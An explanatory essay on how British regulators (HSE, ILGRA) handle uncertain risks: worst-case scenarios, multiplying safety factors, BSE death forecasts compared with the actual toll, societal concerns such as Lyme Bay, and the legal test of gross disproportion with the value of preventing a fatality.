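
Suppose engineers know how far the gas from a chlorine tank would spread and how many people it could kill, but not how often tanks of that design fail. The assessor assumes that the tank will fail and concentrates on limiting the deaths. This assumption takes the unknown probability out of the decision and is not a prediction that the tank will fail.

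In other cases, exposure is certain but its consequences are unknown, as when workers breathe in a new dust every day. The assessor then assumes that the dust causes a particular harm, such as chronic lung disease, and chooses controls to prevent that harm. When a new hazard resembles a familiar one, the HSE also draws on past experience of that general kind of hazard and requires stringent controls.

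Assessors can use sensitivity analysis to test the assumptions in an ordinary assessment, but the HSE accepts that as uncertainty grows, they rely more on precautionary assumptions that nobody can test. Better information reduces the need for these assumptions, but it does not make anyone safer by itself. In the HSE's example, engineers who frequently inspect a critical component learn more about when it might fail, but it remains just as likely to fail until someone acts on what they learn.

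### Whether the HSE assumes the worst

In R2P2, the HSE described a range of scenarios from a "'most likely' worst case" to a "worst case possible", without defining either phrase. The common summary that regulators should default to the worst plausible case leaves out this range. For the chlorine tank, the most likely worst case might be a leak from a valve, and the worst case possible might be the sudden loss of the whole contents. The less the assessor knows, the closer the scenario should be to the worst case possible.

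The HSE sets some limits on the use of worst-case scenarios. Assessors should choose scenarios that "reflect what could happen in reality". The HSE's general bias towards safety is also supposed to match the caution the circumstances call for, which grows with uncertainty and depends on whether the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations.

ILGRA asks officials for a range of scenarios, including both the most likely and the worst where possible. Officials should make cautious assumptions, which usually means giving more weight to the consequences than to the likelihood. But they should temper this caution by keeping their assumptions and controls proportionate and consistent. Comparing the two scenarios shows them how much of the case for a measure depends on the worst one.

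R2P2 also reports the criticism that worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality" can exaggerate risks, alarm the public and lead to disproportionate spending. This criticism is aimed at regulators who rely only on a fixed limit for individual risk, not at the HSE's own scenarios, but it also applies to a badly chosen scenario.

The common summary is therefore about half right. Both ends of the HSE's range are worst cases, and the range excludes scenarios in which the hazard turns out to be harmless. But "default" implies the same starting point for every uncertain hazard, whereas the HSE varies the severity of the scenario with how much is known. The summary fits ILGRA's guidance less well, because ILGRA also wants officials to consider the most likely outcome.

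Neither body gives a formula for choosing a scenario within the range. ILGRA calls for "considered judgement", so two officials following the guidance could choose quite different scenarios.

### Suspected carcinogens and nanomaterials

The HSE illustrates the method with a chemical that might cause cancer. The assessor assumes that exposure will cause cancer, so the chemical comes under the strict controls for known carcinogens.

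The assumption could change what an employer had to do. In 2001 Britain had two kinds of limit on hazardous substances in workplace air. If the HSE's advisers could find a level that posed minimal risk to workers, they could recommend an "occupational exposure standard" there. For substances that might cause cancer or asthma, they often could not identify such a level, so they recommended a "maximum exposure limit" instead. Employers had to reduce exposure as far below this limit as was reasonably practicable.

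Treating a chemical as a carcinogen does not require an estimate of how many workers would fall ill, and it rarely leads to a ban. The HSE knew of relatively few substances or processes that Britain had banned because nobody could control them reliably. One was 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes easily from solid to vapour. An employer who controls a suspected carcinogen that turns out to be harmless has usually wasted some money on ventilation and enclosures, but if the suspicion is right and the employer has waited for proof, workers may develop cancer many years after exposure.

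The HSE later took a similar approach to carbon nanotubes, microscopic tubes that manufacturers use to strengthen other materials. Some are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres, and animal experiments suggest that they could damage the lungs. There is little direct evidence about people, and the toxicity data cannot yet confirm or rule out asbestos-like harm, so the resemblance to asbestos provides the worst case. The HSE's workplace guidance recommends a precautionary approach, with measures such as enclosing the work and filtering the extracted air.

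Making new laws for nanomaterials was harder. According to a European Commission brief, *The Precautionary Principle* (2019), policymakers held back from legislating in the 2000s partly because experts had not agreed on definitions. The Commission recommended a code of conduct for research instead. To collect more information, France required companies to declare each nanomaterial they produced, imported or distributed.

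### People living near a nuclear site

A scenario also needs assumptions about who is exposed. For radiation risks outside a nuclear site, the HSE uses three hypothetical people whose habits would give them the highest "realistically conceivable" doses. They might be:

- a child who is always at home in the house nearest the site, to test the effect of direct radiation from normal operation;
- someone who regularly eats the greatest plausible amount of the local food most affected by the plant's permitted discharges;
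- someone who stays in the most dangerous spot throughout an accidental release, in the weather that causes the greatest exposure.

These are extreme cases, but the assessor must justify them for the particular plant. Keeping them separate also avoids inventing an impossible person who does all three things at once.

The method protects people whose habits are less extreme, without requiring a separate assessment for each neighbour. It can fail if the assessor has overlooked a way of life, so the HSE also checks whether the people actually exposed fit the profiles. It may require stricter controls if the existing ones do not protect those people.

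### How safety factors multiply

Toxicologists often have to base limits for people on animal experiments. They take the highest dose that produced no observed harm and divide it by safety factors, also known as uncertainty factors. The HSE chooses these according to the quality of the data, the severity of the effect, and whether the results come from animals or from cells in a laboratory.

A widely used convention is to divide the highest dose that does animals no harm by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If the highest harmless dose in rats is 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 1 milligram per kilogram a day. If the data are poor, a third factor of ten reduces the limit to 0.1.

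The factors multiply because each covers a different doubt, and all the doubts could be justified at once, though often they will not all be. If people are three times as sensitive as rats, and the most sensitive people are three times as sensitive as the average person, a limit of about 11 milligrams would have been low enough. The usual two factors would have made the limit 11 times stricter than necessary.

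Compounded conservatism is a problem in any assessment that combines several cautious assumptions. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of three independent quantities, each equally uncertain and lognormally distributed (a common pattern for quantities that vary over a wide range). The assessor sets each at a level that its true value has a 5% chance of exceeding. The chance that the true risk exceeds the estimate is then about 0.2%, or 1 in 460. With five such quantities, it falls to about 1 in 8,500. An assessor who meant to plan for a 1-in-20 case is then planning for a much less likely one, perhaps without noticing.

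British assessments of BSE and related diseases relied on several assumptions of this kind. Grist (2005), in *Transmissible Spongiform Encephalopathy Risk Assessment*, reviewed 19 of them. The first step was to estimate the total amount of infection in a source such as a group of carcasses:

L = (n × p × t × i) ÷ s

Here *n* is the number of animals, *p* is the proportion infected, *t* is the mass of infected tissue in each animal, and *i* is the infectivity per gram. The species barrier, *s*, allows for how hard it is for the disease to pass from the animal to a person. The result, *L*, is measured in doses that would each give an average person a 50% chance of infection. Overstating each of *p*, *t* and *i* by a factor of three would make *L* 27 times too high.

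The assessors used worst-case values for only some inputs. For cattle, most used an estimate that 0.54% were infected. But they often assumed that infected animals carried as much infection as those with full symptoms, although experiments suggested that infectivity in cattle peaked around the time symptoms appeared. They generally assumed that even the smallest dose carried some risk. Some assessments of sheep assumed every animal was of the most susceptible genetic type, although researchers had failed to infect the most resistant type by mouth.

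Most of the assessments used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from a range for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result. This avoids setting every quantity to its worst value at once, but it does not correct a cautious assumption that applies to every run, such as the assumption that no dose is safe.

Excessive caution is also relatively common in the nuclear industry, according to *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases*, a guide to the documents in which operators argue that a plant is safe. Its symptoms include a large and expensive safety case, and a long list of shortfalls at a plant when a similar or more hazardous one has few or none. People may also stop believing the safety case. ILGRA's advice to disclose any uncertainty factors already in an assessment could help officials avoid adding a second margin for the same uncertainty.

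### Forecasts of human deaths from BSE

Forecasts of deaths from variant CJD, the human form of BSE, provide a rare chance to compare worst cases with what happened. By 2000, scientists knew that people had caught the disease, but not how many were infected or how long symptoms would take to appear. That year, Ghani and colleagues forecast a final toll of anywhere from several dozen to 136,000, as Ingham (2003) later reported for Agence France-Presse.

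*Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2002) gave a 95% confidence interval of 50 to 50,000 future human deaths from BSE in cattle. It also included three scenarios for possible BSE infection in sheep. In the best, as Scientific American reported, the disease did not spread within or between flocks. In the worst, the upper limit for human deaths rose to 150,000. There was little evidence to choose between the scenarios, partly because researchers in an earlier study had mistakenly tested cattle tissue instead of sheep tissue.

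The government did not treat the worst sheep scenario as a forecast. *Food agency cools sheep BSE fears* (Davies, 2002) reported that the Food Standards Agency, which had commissioned the research, called the risk theoretical and did not advise people to stop eating lamb. The worst case was still useful for planning, because Ferguson and colleagues had shown that further restrictions on sheep products could cut any such risk by up to 90%.

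*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) puts the actual toll in Britain at 178, with the last known death in 2016. About 75 of these deaths occurred after 2001, so the outcome was near the bottom of the 2002 range for infected cattle. The upper limit from 2000 was about 760 times the eventual toll.

Later forecasts did not improve steadily. In 2003, researchers at Imperial College London expected about 40 more deaths by 2080, with a worst case of 540 (FoodNavigator, *vCJD research uncovers new findings*, 2003). Around 50 people have died since then, so this forecast has been fairly accurate so far. But in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, Garske and Ghani (2010) expected a long tail of cases among people with other genetic types and recipients of infected blood. Their central estimate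 was 390 future cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000. By the end of 2023 there had been seven. The forecast covers a longer period, but so far even its lower limit looks too high.

The low toll shows why a government should not plan around the upper limit alone. Planning around the most likely outcome would also have failed in 1989, when the Southwood working party thought human infection most unlikely. The early upper limits may still have been reasonable, since a few years of deaths could not rule out a large number of infections with a very long incubation period. The offal ban may also have been necessary, since more people would have eaten infected tissue without it.

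Central estimates can be too low even after an epidemic has begun. Roberts and colleagues tested their model by fitting it to cases up to 2006. It predicted about seven cases from 2007 to 2023 in the most susceptible genetic group, but there were 18.

Roberts and colleagues also offer a worst case that people can check. Their main model gives a 48% chance that Britain will have no more cases, while their pessimistic scenario has 65 more. Under that scenario, five or six people should have developed the disease between 2024 and 2026, but surveillance had found no sign of this by September 2025. Such checks matter because old precautions can cause harm. Roberts and colleagues note, for example, that the disposable instruments introduced for tonsil operations may have been less safe than reusable ones.

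### Choosing scenarios to suit a conclusion

Because the choice of scenario can determine the result, people may choose one that supports a decision they have already made. A campaigner can insist on the worst case, while a company can dismiss it as not credible. For example, when operators of major chemical sites submitted their first safety reports to the HSE under regulations introduced in 1984, many left out severe but unlikely accidents, calling them "non credible" without justifying the assumption.

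Judgements about what is credible can greatly change an estimate, even when made in good faith. LSHTM's *New findings allay fears over large-scale epidemic of vCJD* reports a study of how many people might die after catching variant CJD from blood transfusions. The worst case was 300 future deaths with the precautions then in place, but it fell to about 50 when the researchers kept only the scenarios they thought biologically plausible. Roberts and colleagues count only three clinical cases from transfusion in total, and none since 2006, so the lower figure was closer to the truth.

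Less visible assumptions can matter just as much. *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal* (Stirling, 2003) cites a comparison of 63 risk assessments covering eight ways of generating electricity. Many of the studies gave precise figures, but the results for any one technology differed by several orders of magnitude. The ranges overlapped so much that it was impossible to tell which technology was safest.

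Using several scenarios makes it harder to hide such choices. ADMLC (2014), a British committee on how pollutants spread through the air, considered the use of a single "reasonable worst case" in emergencies. It agreed that planners need such cases to make sure a system can cope, but thought a response built around only one would focus too much on how bad things might get. There may be several worst cases, each bad in a different way, so it recommended presenting scenarios that span the possibilities.

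The main British safeguard is disclosure. The HSE commits to explaining why it chose a method and being open about its assumptions, and ILGRA expects officials to publish the assumptions behind their scenarios. Critics can then propose different assumptions and see whether the decision changes, but disclosure cannot settle a disagreement about an assumption that nobody can test.

### Stirling's objection about ignorance

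Andy Stirling argues against relying on scenarios under ignorance, when people have no reliable probabilities and their list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. He distinguishes ignorance from three other states of knowledge by whether people can define the outcomes and whether they can give them probabilities. Under risk, they can do both. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, and Stirling accepts that sensitivity tests and scenarios are usually the best tools available. Under ambiguity, they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to compare them.

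Scenarios can't cover dangers that nobody has imagined. Stirling argues that in cases such as BSE and CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, the difficulty lay less in estimating probabilities than in foreseeing the possibility at all. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase "pretence at knowledge" to criticise assessments that treat ignorance as a measurable risk. A neat set of scenarios could create the same false confidence.

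Stirling would pay more attention to properties that make mistakes harder to reverse, such as whether a substance persists in the environment, travels easily or builds up in living things. He also wants more monitoring of workers and the environment, and a comparison of each product with its alternatives. CFCs, for example, are very stable, so a regulator who worried about persistence could have been wary of them before anyone understood the damage to the ozone layer.

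BSE supports his argument only for the period before pathologists recognised the disease. By February 1989, the Southwood report had warned of what would follow if people could catch it, and officials could have turned that warning into a scenario in which people caught it from apparently healthy cattle. By then they had imagined the danger but given it too little weight.

The HSE would probably accept much of the objection, since it distinguishes ignorance from uncertainty and relies on wide consultation to reduce ignorance. Some controls also work without a complete list of possible accidents. The HSE prefers designs that avoid a hazard, and expects nuclear plants to have multiple barriers in case one fails. A barrier designed for one kind of accident may also contain an accident that nobody foresaw.

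Stirling's own remedies have limits. Monitoring may detect harm only after people have suffered it, as the Edinburgh unit's did with variant CJD. Stirling recognises that field research could be dangerous if the possible harm is irreversible. His 2016 framework, summarised in the Commission's *The Precautionary Principle*, keeps scenarios but calls for regulators to examine a wider range of them. Scientifically uncertain threats get a broader precautionary appraisal, politically disputed ones go to public deliberation, and ordinary risk assessment is reserved for threats that are neither.

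## Societal concerns as a ground for control

The scenarios in R2P2 describe the harm a hazard could do to people, but the HSE also considers how society would react to that harm. The HSE may want strict controls on an activity that poses very little risk to any one person, because an accident could cause a public outcry and destroy confidence in the authorities.

### What counts as a societal concern

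The HSE separates individual concerns from societal ones. Individual concerns are about how a risk affects someone's own life, family and possessions. People may accept a high risk they have chosen, such as rock climbing, but object to a much smaller one imposed on them. Societal concerns are about harm that would affect society and could have repercussions for the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government. The HSE's examples are nuclear power, rail travel and genetic modification.

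"Societal risk" is the part of societal concerns that comes from the possibility of many deaths in a single event. A train crash that killed 40 people would be an example, but 40 separate car crashes that each killed one person would not.

According to the HSE, hazards that raise societal concerns tend to share some of these features:

- they could kill many people at once;
- people find it hard to judge the threat by intuition;
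- they expose vulnerable groups, such as children;
- some people bear more of the risk while others get more of the benefit;
- they leave some of the risk to future generations, as toxic waste does.

Hazards that are familiar, voluntary and individual in their effects rarely raise societal concerns. Bungee jumping is one example, though the authorities may still regulate it to prevent needless risks.

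The HSE also worries that after a disaster people may lose confidence in the safety rules and the bodies that enforce them, even if the accident was very unlikely and the rules were very good. This matters because most people cannot avoid modern risks or assess them themselves. Someone who refuses to travel by car or plane may find it hard to get a job, and nobody can tell by looking whether a new chemical will make them ill in 20 years. People therefore have to rely on a regulator, and a regulator they distrust cannot reassure them even when it is right.

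If lost trust counts as a harm, a regulator could use it to justify measures that mainly protect its own reputation. The HSE accepts that such decisions are "intensely political" and says that regulators usually make them case by case. They mainly weigh the money and time a control would take against the total harm to society in the worst case.

### How concern changes a decision

The height of the tolerability triangle reflects societal concerns as well as individual risk, so strong societal concern can move an activity into a higher band even when the risk to each person is low. The HSE has no formula for combining the two. It does not need one for most workplace hazards, because they raise little societal concern and it can place them in a band by individual risk alone.

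Concern also affects the risk assessment. The HSE gives more weight to the consequences of a hazard, relative to its likelihood, if the hazard could affect future generations or cause severe harm, such as a major explosion in a built-up area. William Holmes, an HSE official, went further in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, which he wrote in a personal capacity while R2P2 was still a draft. He listed societal concerns among the factors that decide how severe a worst-case scenario should be. In the final text of R2P2, the HSE linked the choice of scenario only to the degree of uncertainty. This is the safer rule, because people cannot use a scenario to judge whether their worry is justified if that worry made the scenario more severe.

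Societal concerns have a clearer effect on the form of regulation. The HSE first asks whether the general duties in the 1974 Act are enough. If not, it considers guidance, then approved codes of practice, which a firm may depart from only if it can show that it has complied with the law in another way. It then considers regulations that set goals and, finally, regulations that prescribe specific measures. At each step, the need to address societal concerns is a recognised reason to move to the next. In 2000, for example, regulations made 14 principles of good practice legal requirements for work with genetically modified micro-organisms.

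The most demanding regulations require firms to notify the HSE of a hazard, submit a safety case, or obtain a licence. The HSE generally treats these as a last resort because they use a lot of resources.

The HSE considers a ban if no control can bring a risk down to a tolerable level. Sometimes this is technically impossible, as with the carcinogen 2-naphthylamine. The HSE will also consider a ban if it cannot allay societal concerns, even if experts think the available controls are adequate. Most people may still believe that firms will not always follow those controls, or doubt that anyone should be taking the risk at all.

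Doubt that firms will follow the rules is a reasonable objection, as the lapses under the offal ban showed, and the public may spot this problem better than experts. An objection to the risk itself is a moral or political judgement, which no safety measure can resolve. In both cases the HSE looks for evidence of society's view in "existing democratic processes and regulatory mechanisms", so a hostile press campaign would not be enough evidence.

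Bans of this kind are rare, partly because stricter regulation often reassures people enough. A ban may also not solve the whole problem. For example, asbestos is already in many buildings, so someone has to remove it before the buildings are demolished.

### Adventure centres, gas and lead

In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Ministers asked the Health and Safety Commission to consult on licensing companies that provide activities such as caving, climbing and watersports. The Commission noted in its consultation document that few people had died in these activities, and that licensing was normally for work that could endanger large numbers of people, such as making explosives or running a nuclear plant. The public still wanted licences, and the scheme began in April 1996 under a 1995 Act.

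The HSE uses the Lyme Bay case to show that societal concerns can outweigh both individual risk and a comparison of costs and benefits. It gives the risk of death from canoeing in the late 1990s as 1 in 750,000 outings. This assumed about three million outings a year, which implies around four deaths annually. At Lyme Bay, four people had died in one day, all of them young. The HSE suggests that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that help young people develop by giving them difficult challenges.

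The demand for licences had a factual basis too. In 1994 a court convicted the company that ran the trip, and its managing director, of manslaughter. A low average death rate is weak evidence of how safe the worst centre is, and parents could not easily tell which centre that was.

The HSE became the scheme's licensing authority in 2007. In 2010 Lord Young, who had reviewed health and safety law for the government, recommended replacing the licences with a code of practice, but the scheme has lasted.

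Gas safety is a similar case. Between 1994/95 and 1998/99, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning from gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people in Great Britain each year. This is within the broadly acceptable band, but it amounts to nearly 40 deaths a year. Some of these incidents happened because landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks. Their tenants, who were often young, faced a much higher risk than the average. If, say, 1% of the population lived in badly maintained rented homes and suffered half the deaths, their risk would be about 1 in 30,000 a year.

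The HSE concluded that such concerns "override averaged numerical considerations". It took firm enforcement action where appropriate and ran publicity about annual safety checks. These measures dealt with the unfairness that had caused the concern without requiring stricter standards for every gas user.

The clearest example of a ban comes from the lead industry. The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 1998 barred people under 18 and women of reproductive capacity from certain jobs in lead smelting, lead refining and the manufacture of lead-acid batteries, where exposure can be high. Both restrictions had begun mainly for ethical reasons. By 1998 the restriction on women also had scientific support, because researchers had found that lead was more dangerous to a foetus than to an adult. For the restriction on young people, the HSE relied on a public consultation that showed continuing concern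 about employing them in such work.

The HSE presents the restriction on young workers as one of very few outright bans based on societal concerns. The ban is narrow because factories can still employ adult men and other women to do the same work. New lead regulations in 2002 kept both restrictions.

### The limit on accidents with many deaths

The HSE has a numerical limit for only one kind of societal concern, the risk of many deaths in a single event. It proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plants and stores one company controls at a site, a pipeline across the country, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

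Because the limit covers the whole activity, an assessor has to add the frequencies of every accident that could kill at least 50 people. Suppose a chemical site could have an explosion that kills 60 people, a toxic leak that kills 80, and a larger leak that kills 200. The first two each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the third has a frequency of 1 in 20,000. Each accident on its own is rarer than the limit, but their combined frequency is 1 in 4,000 a year, so the risk from the site is intolerable.

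Repeating this sum for different numbers of deaths produces a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve. Its horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and its vertical axis shows how often accidents are likely to kill N or more people. The HSE used these curves to compare industrial accidents with natural disasters, which society has to live with.

A separate limit is necessary because looking only at individual risk can obscure the possibility of a disaster. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and are all equally exposed to an accident that would kill 50 of them. If its frequency is 1 in 5,000 a year, each resident's annual risk of death is 1 in a million, which is on the edge of being broadly acceptable, even though the accident is close to intolerable under the HSE's limit for large accidents.

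The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where many people lived near large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after safety improvements ministers judged that the remaining risk was just tolerable. A Health and Safety Commission committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods. This is a weak basis for a national standard, because it reflects what ministers accepted at one existing site, where closing the plants would have been expensive, and does not show that the residents agreed.

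The HSE calls the method helpful "in the absence of much else", and in 2001 it was already reviewing some of its criteria for large accidents. It acknowledges that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, particularly where society has some choice about accepting the hazard, and that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The HSE also had no agreed way to compare the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or to weigh a dreaded disease or irreversible harm to future generations.

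Extending the limit to other numbers of deaths requires a further judgement. The permitted frequency could fall in proportion to the number of deaths, so that an accident killing 500 or more could happen at most once in 50,000 years. If society particularly dislikes large disasters, the frequency could instead fall with the square of the number of deaths, making the limit once in 500,000 years. In R2P2, the HSE does not choose between these options and refers readers to other work on the techniques.

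The HSE is stricter about new housing near a hazardous chemical plant, because refusing planning permission costs much less than making an existing development safer. It advises against most significant housing developments if a resident's risk of death would be more than 10 in a million a year, and raises no safety objection if the risk would be below 1 in a million. In between, it looks more closely at factors like how many people would live there and how vulnerable they would be. In 2007, the HSE consulted on new policies for societal risk around major hazard sites.

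### Who decides

On societal concerns, a firm has to take only the measures that the regulator has set out in regulations and the associated guidance. It does not have to work out how worried the public is, or consider effects on society that it cannot control. A railway company, for instance, does not have to work out whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. The government can properly consider that question.

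The HSE also limits its own role. People sometimes ask it to intervene when their real objection is that others will profit from a development while they put up with noise, a spoiled view or a fall in house prices. The HSE may then advise that the matter belongs elsewhere in the political system, or it may consider only the safety measures and leave the decision on whether the activity should exist to the democratic process, as it did with nuclear power.

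This division of labour is hard to reconcile with the HSE's willingness to consider a ban when people doubt that a risk is worth taking at all. In practice, elected politicians usually have the final say. The adventure licences, for instance, began with a request from ministers and an Act of Parliament. But officials still had to interpret the public's mood when advising on what to propose, and R2P2 gave them little guidance on how to do it.

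### Whether public alarm can override the evidence

Critics can object that a regulator who responds to societal concerns will spend too much on whatever frightens people most. The money might save more lives if spent on a familiar danger that nobody campaigns about. In R2P2, the HSE acknowledges that publicity can make a risk seem larger than it is. It notes that the media often report risks in isolated pieces and that heavy coverage of an airline crash can increase fear of flying. It warns against "regulating slavishly" when people demand quick action, because the concern may pass and the resulting rules are costly.

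The objection is stronger because the idea is vague. If nobody can say precisely what a societal concern is, it is hard to show that a regulator has given one too much weight. Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen called the term "nebulous" in *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, a report the HSE commissioned in 2002, and noted that it meant different things to different people. A later HSE-funded report, *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, described the concept as important but arguably still elusive.

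It is also unclear whose concerns count. The HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* describes society as a collection of groups whose concerns often conflict. It concludes that attempts to manage risk are unlikely to succeed if they ignore the rewards of taking risks or exclude important groups. For example, a rule that made canoeing trips safe but most of them too expensive would deprive children of something valuable.

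One reply is that the public is less gullible than the criticism assumes. In research on the media and risk, the HSE (2001) found that people draw on personal experience and several sources of information rather than passively accepting what experts tell them. It also found that social amplification theory, which the HSE had used in R2P2 to explain how publicity magnifies fear, did not fully explain the media's influence. These findings show that public concern can contain useful information, but not that it is usually right.

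The Treasury offered a more practical reply. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) includes a tool that helps officials find out why people are concerned before they decide what to do. Officials gather evidence from sources such as interviews, focus groups and media reports, and score six indicators from 1 to 5. Psychological research had linked each indicator to how worried people are about a risk. The guidance suggests different responses to different causes:

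| Indicator | What produces the highest score | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The risk is completely new | Raise awareness among the people at risk |
| Understanding | Everyone understands the risk poorly | Do more research and take more precautions |
| Fairness | A small minority benefits at everyone else's expense | Direct help to the groups at risk |
| Fear | The effects are catastrophic, permanent and greatly feared | Provide reassurance if the evidence does not justify more controls |
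| Control | Others impose the risk and people cannot limit it | Let people give informed consent, or strengthen the regulator |
| Trust | People distrust both those who create the risk and those who manage it | Use trusted third parties and show that the regulator is independent |

Officials do not add the scores together. The indicators overlap, so a total could count the same worry twice, and it would hide the reasons for concern and any disagreement between groups. The tool is meant to inform decisions, so a high score does not oblige anyone to regulate.

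Gas safety shows how the tool could help. People are familiar with gas and broadly understand its dangers, so familiarity and understanding would score low as concerns. A tenant with a negligent landlord has little control over the boiler and little reason to trust the landlord, so control and trust would score high. Those high scores would point towards enforcement against landlords, which the HSE chose, rather than a leaflet explaining that gas is safe on average.

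The HM Treasury guidance also makes it harder for alarm to justify unlimited spending. Officials should first look for a cheaper way to deal with the concern, such as better communication or involving the public in the decision. If only very expensive measures would reassure people, officials can show them what else the money could buy and ask whether they still want to go ahead. Continued support may be a legitimate reason to spend more than usual, but the government should publish its reasons and review the decision periodically, since opinion can change.

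The Treasury holds that everyone has the same right to raise a concern, but that people with the relevant expertise should be the main judges of whether it is valid. This is a good approach when the evidence is clear, but when the science is uncertain, as it was with BSE, the experts may have little basis for that judgement.

The guidance recognises that some concerns arise from uncertainties on which there is little evidence either way. It recommends bringing the affected groups together in these cases to weigh the danger of too little protection against that of too much. In 2002, for instance, the National Radiological Protection Board, which advised on radiation safety, held a public meeting in Birmingham about the possible health risks of power lines. Scientific evidence was lacking, and countries differed in how they controlled the possible risk. The board surveyed the participants afterwards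 and used what it learned in its recommendations on limiting exposure.

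## Weighing costs against an uncertain risk

A firm can object that a safety measure costs too much, even when the public is very concerned about the hazard. Under British law, this objection succeeds only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Comparing the two is difficult when nobody can estimate how likely the harm is.

### Edwards and gross disproportion

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, died when part of the wall of an underground road fell on him. A hidden patch of smooth, slippery material had weakened the wall. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave the mine's owner an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

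The National Coal Board argued that the wall had looked strong. It also argued that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1949 because the Board needed to support only the roads that required it, and had not worked out which those were.

Lord Justice Asquith set out the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and has a defence only if the two are in "gross disproportion", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident, so a firm cannot justify its failure to prevent a death with a calculation made afterwards.

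A similar rock fall led to the opposite result in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954). An unusual geological fault had caused a fall that killed a miner, and nobody knew how to detect such faults beforehand. The House of Lords held that the owner did not have to prop every roof. Lord Reid noted that the danger was very rare, and that props would have been expensive, would have given only partial protection, and might have made miners feel safer than they were.

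In 2011 the UK Supreme Court cast doubt on how large the disproportion must be. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* concerned factory workers whose hearing had suffered from years of noise. The Court of Appeal had said that an employer could refuse a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion". Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. In *Factory fit*, a commentary on the case, the lawyer O'Leary reads the three judges in the majority as requiring some disproportion but not a gross one. The two dissenting judges thought the disproportion had to be gross.

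Lord Mance's remark was not necessary to decide the case, which arose under the Factories Act 1961, and the HSE still applies the test from *Edwards*. But the disagreement makes the government's promised definition of "grossly disproportionate" for nuclear employers more important. The government expects to complete its nuclear reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

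### The value of preventing a fatality

To compare costs and risks in money, the HSE needs a price for safety. In R2P2 it valued preventing a fatality at about £1 million in 2001 prices, the figure the transport department used for road schemes. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would spend £1 million in total and could expect one fewer death. The figure is not the worth of a particular person's life, or the compensation a court would award for a death.

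The HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them, and it planned research to check this. For deafness, skin disease and other injuries, it often based the value on how bad people thought the harm was compared with death.

A firm's own losses from a death are much smaller. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the average cost to an employer of a fatal workplace accident at £111,200 in 2025 prices. A firm that considered only its own finances would therefore spend far too little on safety.

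Costs and benefits may also fall in different years. In 2001 the HSE discounted both by 6% a year, because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and pay for them later. But it also increased the value of safety by 4% a year, reasoning that people would pay more for it as they grew richer. Together, these rates made preventing a death in 30 years' time worth about 56% as much as preventing one immediately. Without the increase, it would have been worth 17% as much. The HSE's current cost-benefit guidance uses an effective rate of 1.5% a year for safety benefits, which raises the figure to about 64%. The HSE recognised in R2P2 that these conventions might need rethinking for effects far in the future.

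### How large a disproportion is gross

R2P2 contains no number for gross disproportion. The HSE says only that there should be a "transparent bias on the side of health and safety", matched to the precaution the circumstances warrant.

The numbers people usually quote come from the HSE's guidance for its own inspectors. According to its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, nuclear inspectors started from figures in the HSE's submission to the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, a measure could cost up to three times its benefits before the cost counted as grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the limit was twice the benefits if the risk was low and ten times if it was high.

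Inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants use similar figures, set out in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (HID was HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate). The factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. In between, it is a matter of professional judgement.

*Fingleton Review Comment*, from the think tank Policy Exchange, complains that nuclear builders must abandon straightforward cost-benefit analysis and use ratios of 10:1 or 2:1 instead. That description makes the test sound more mechanical than it is. The HSE describes the numbers as rules of thumb, has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider.

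There is also a practical case for the bias. The HSE warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A measure that appears to cost ten times its benefits may therefore be worth its cost if the accident is ten times more likely than the assessor thought. But the estimate may also be too high, which would make the measure even worse value than it seemed.

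### An accident that would kill 50 people

Suppose an accident would kill 50 people and a safety measure would prevent it completely. The most that a firm would have to spend on the measure each year is:

annual frequency × deaths × value of preventing a fatality × disproportion factor

With a value of £1 million and a factor of 10, the results are:

| Frequency of the accident | Expected deaths a year | Value of preventing them | Spending limit a year |
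|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million a year | 0.00005 | £50 | £500 |
| 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.01 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
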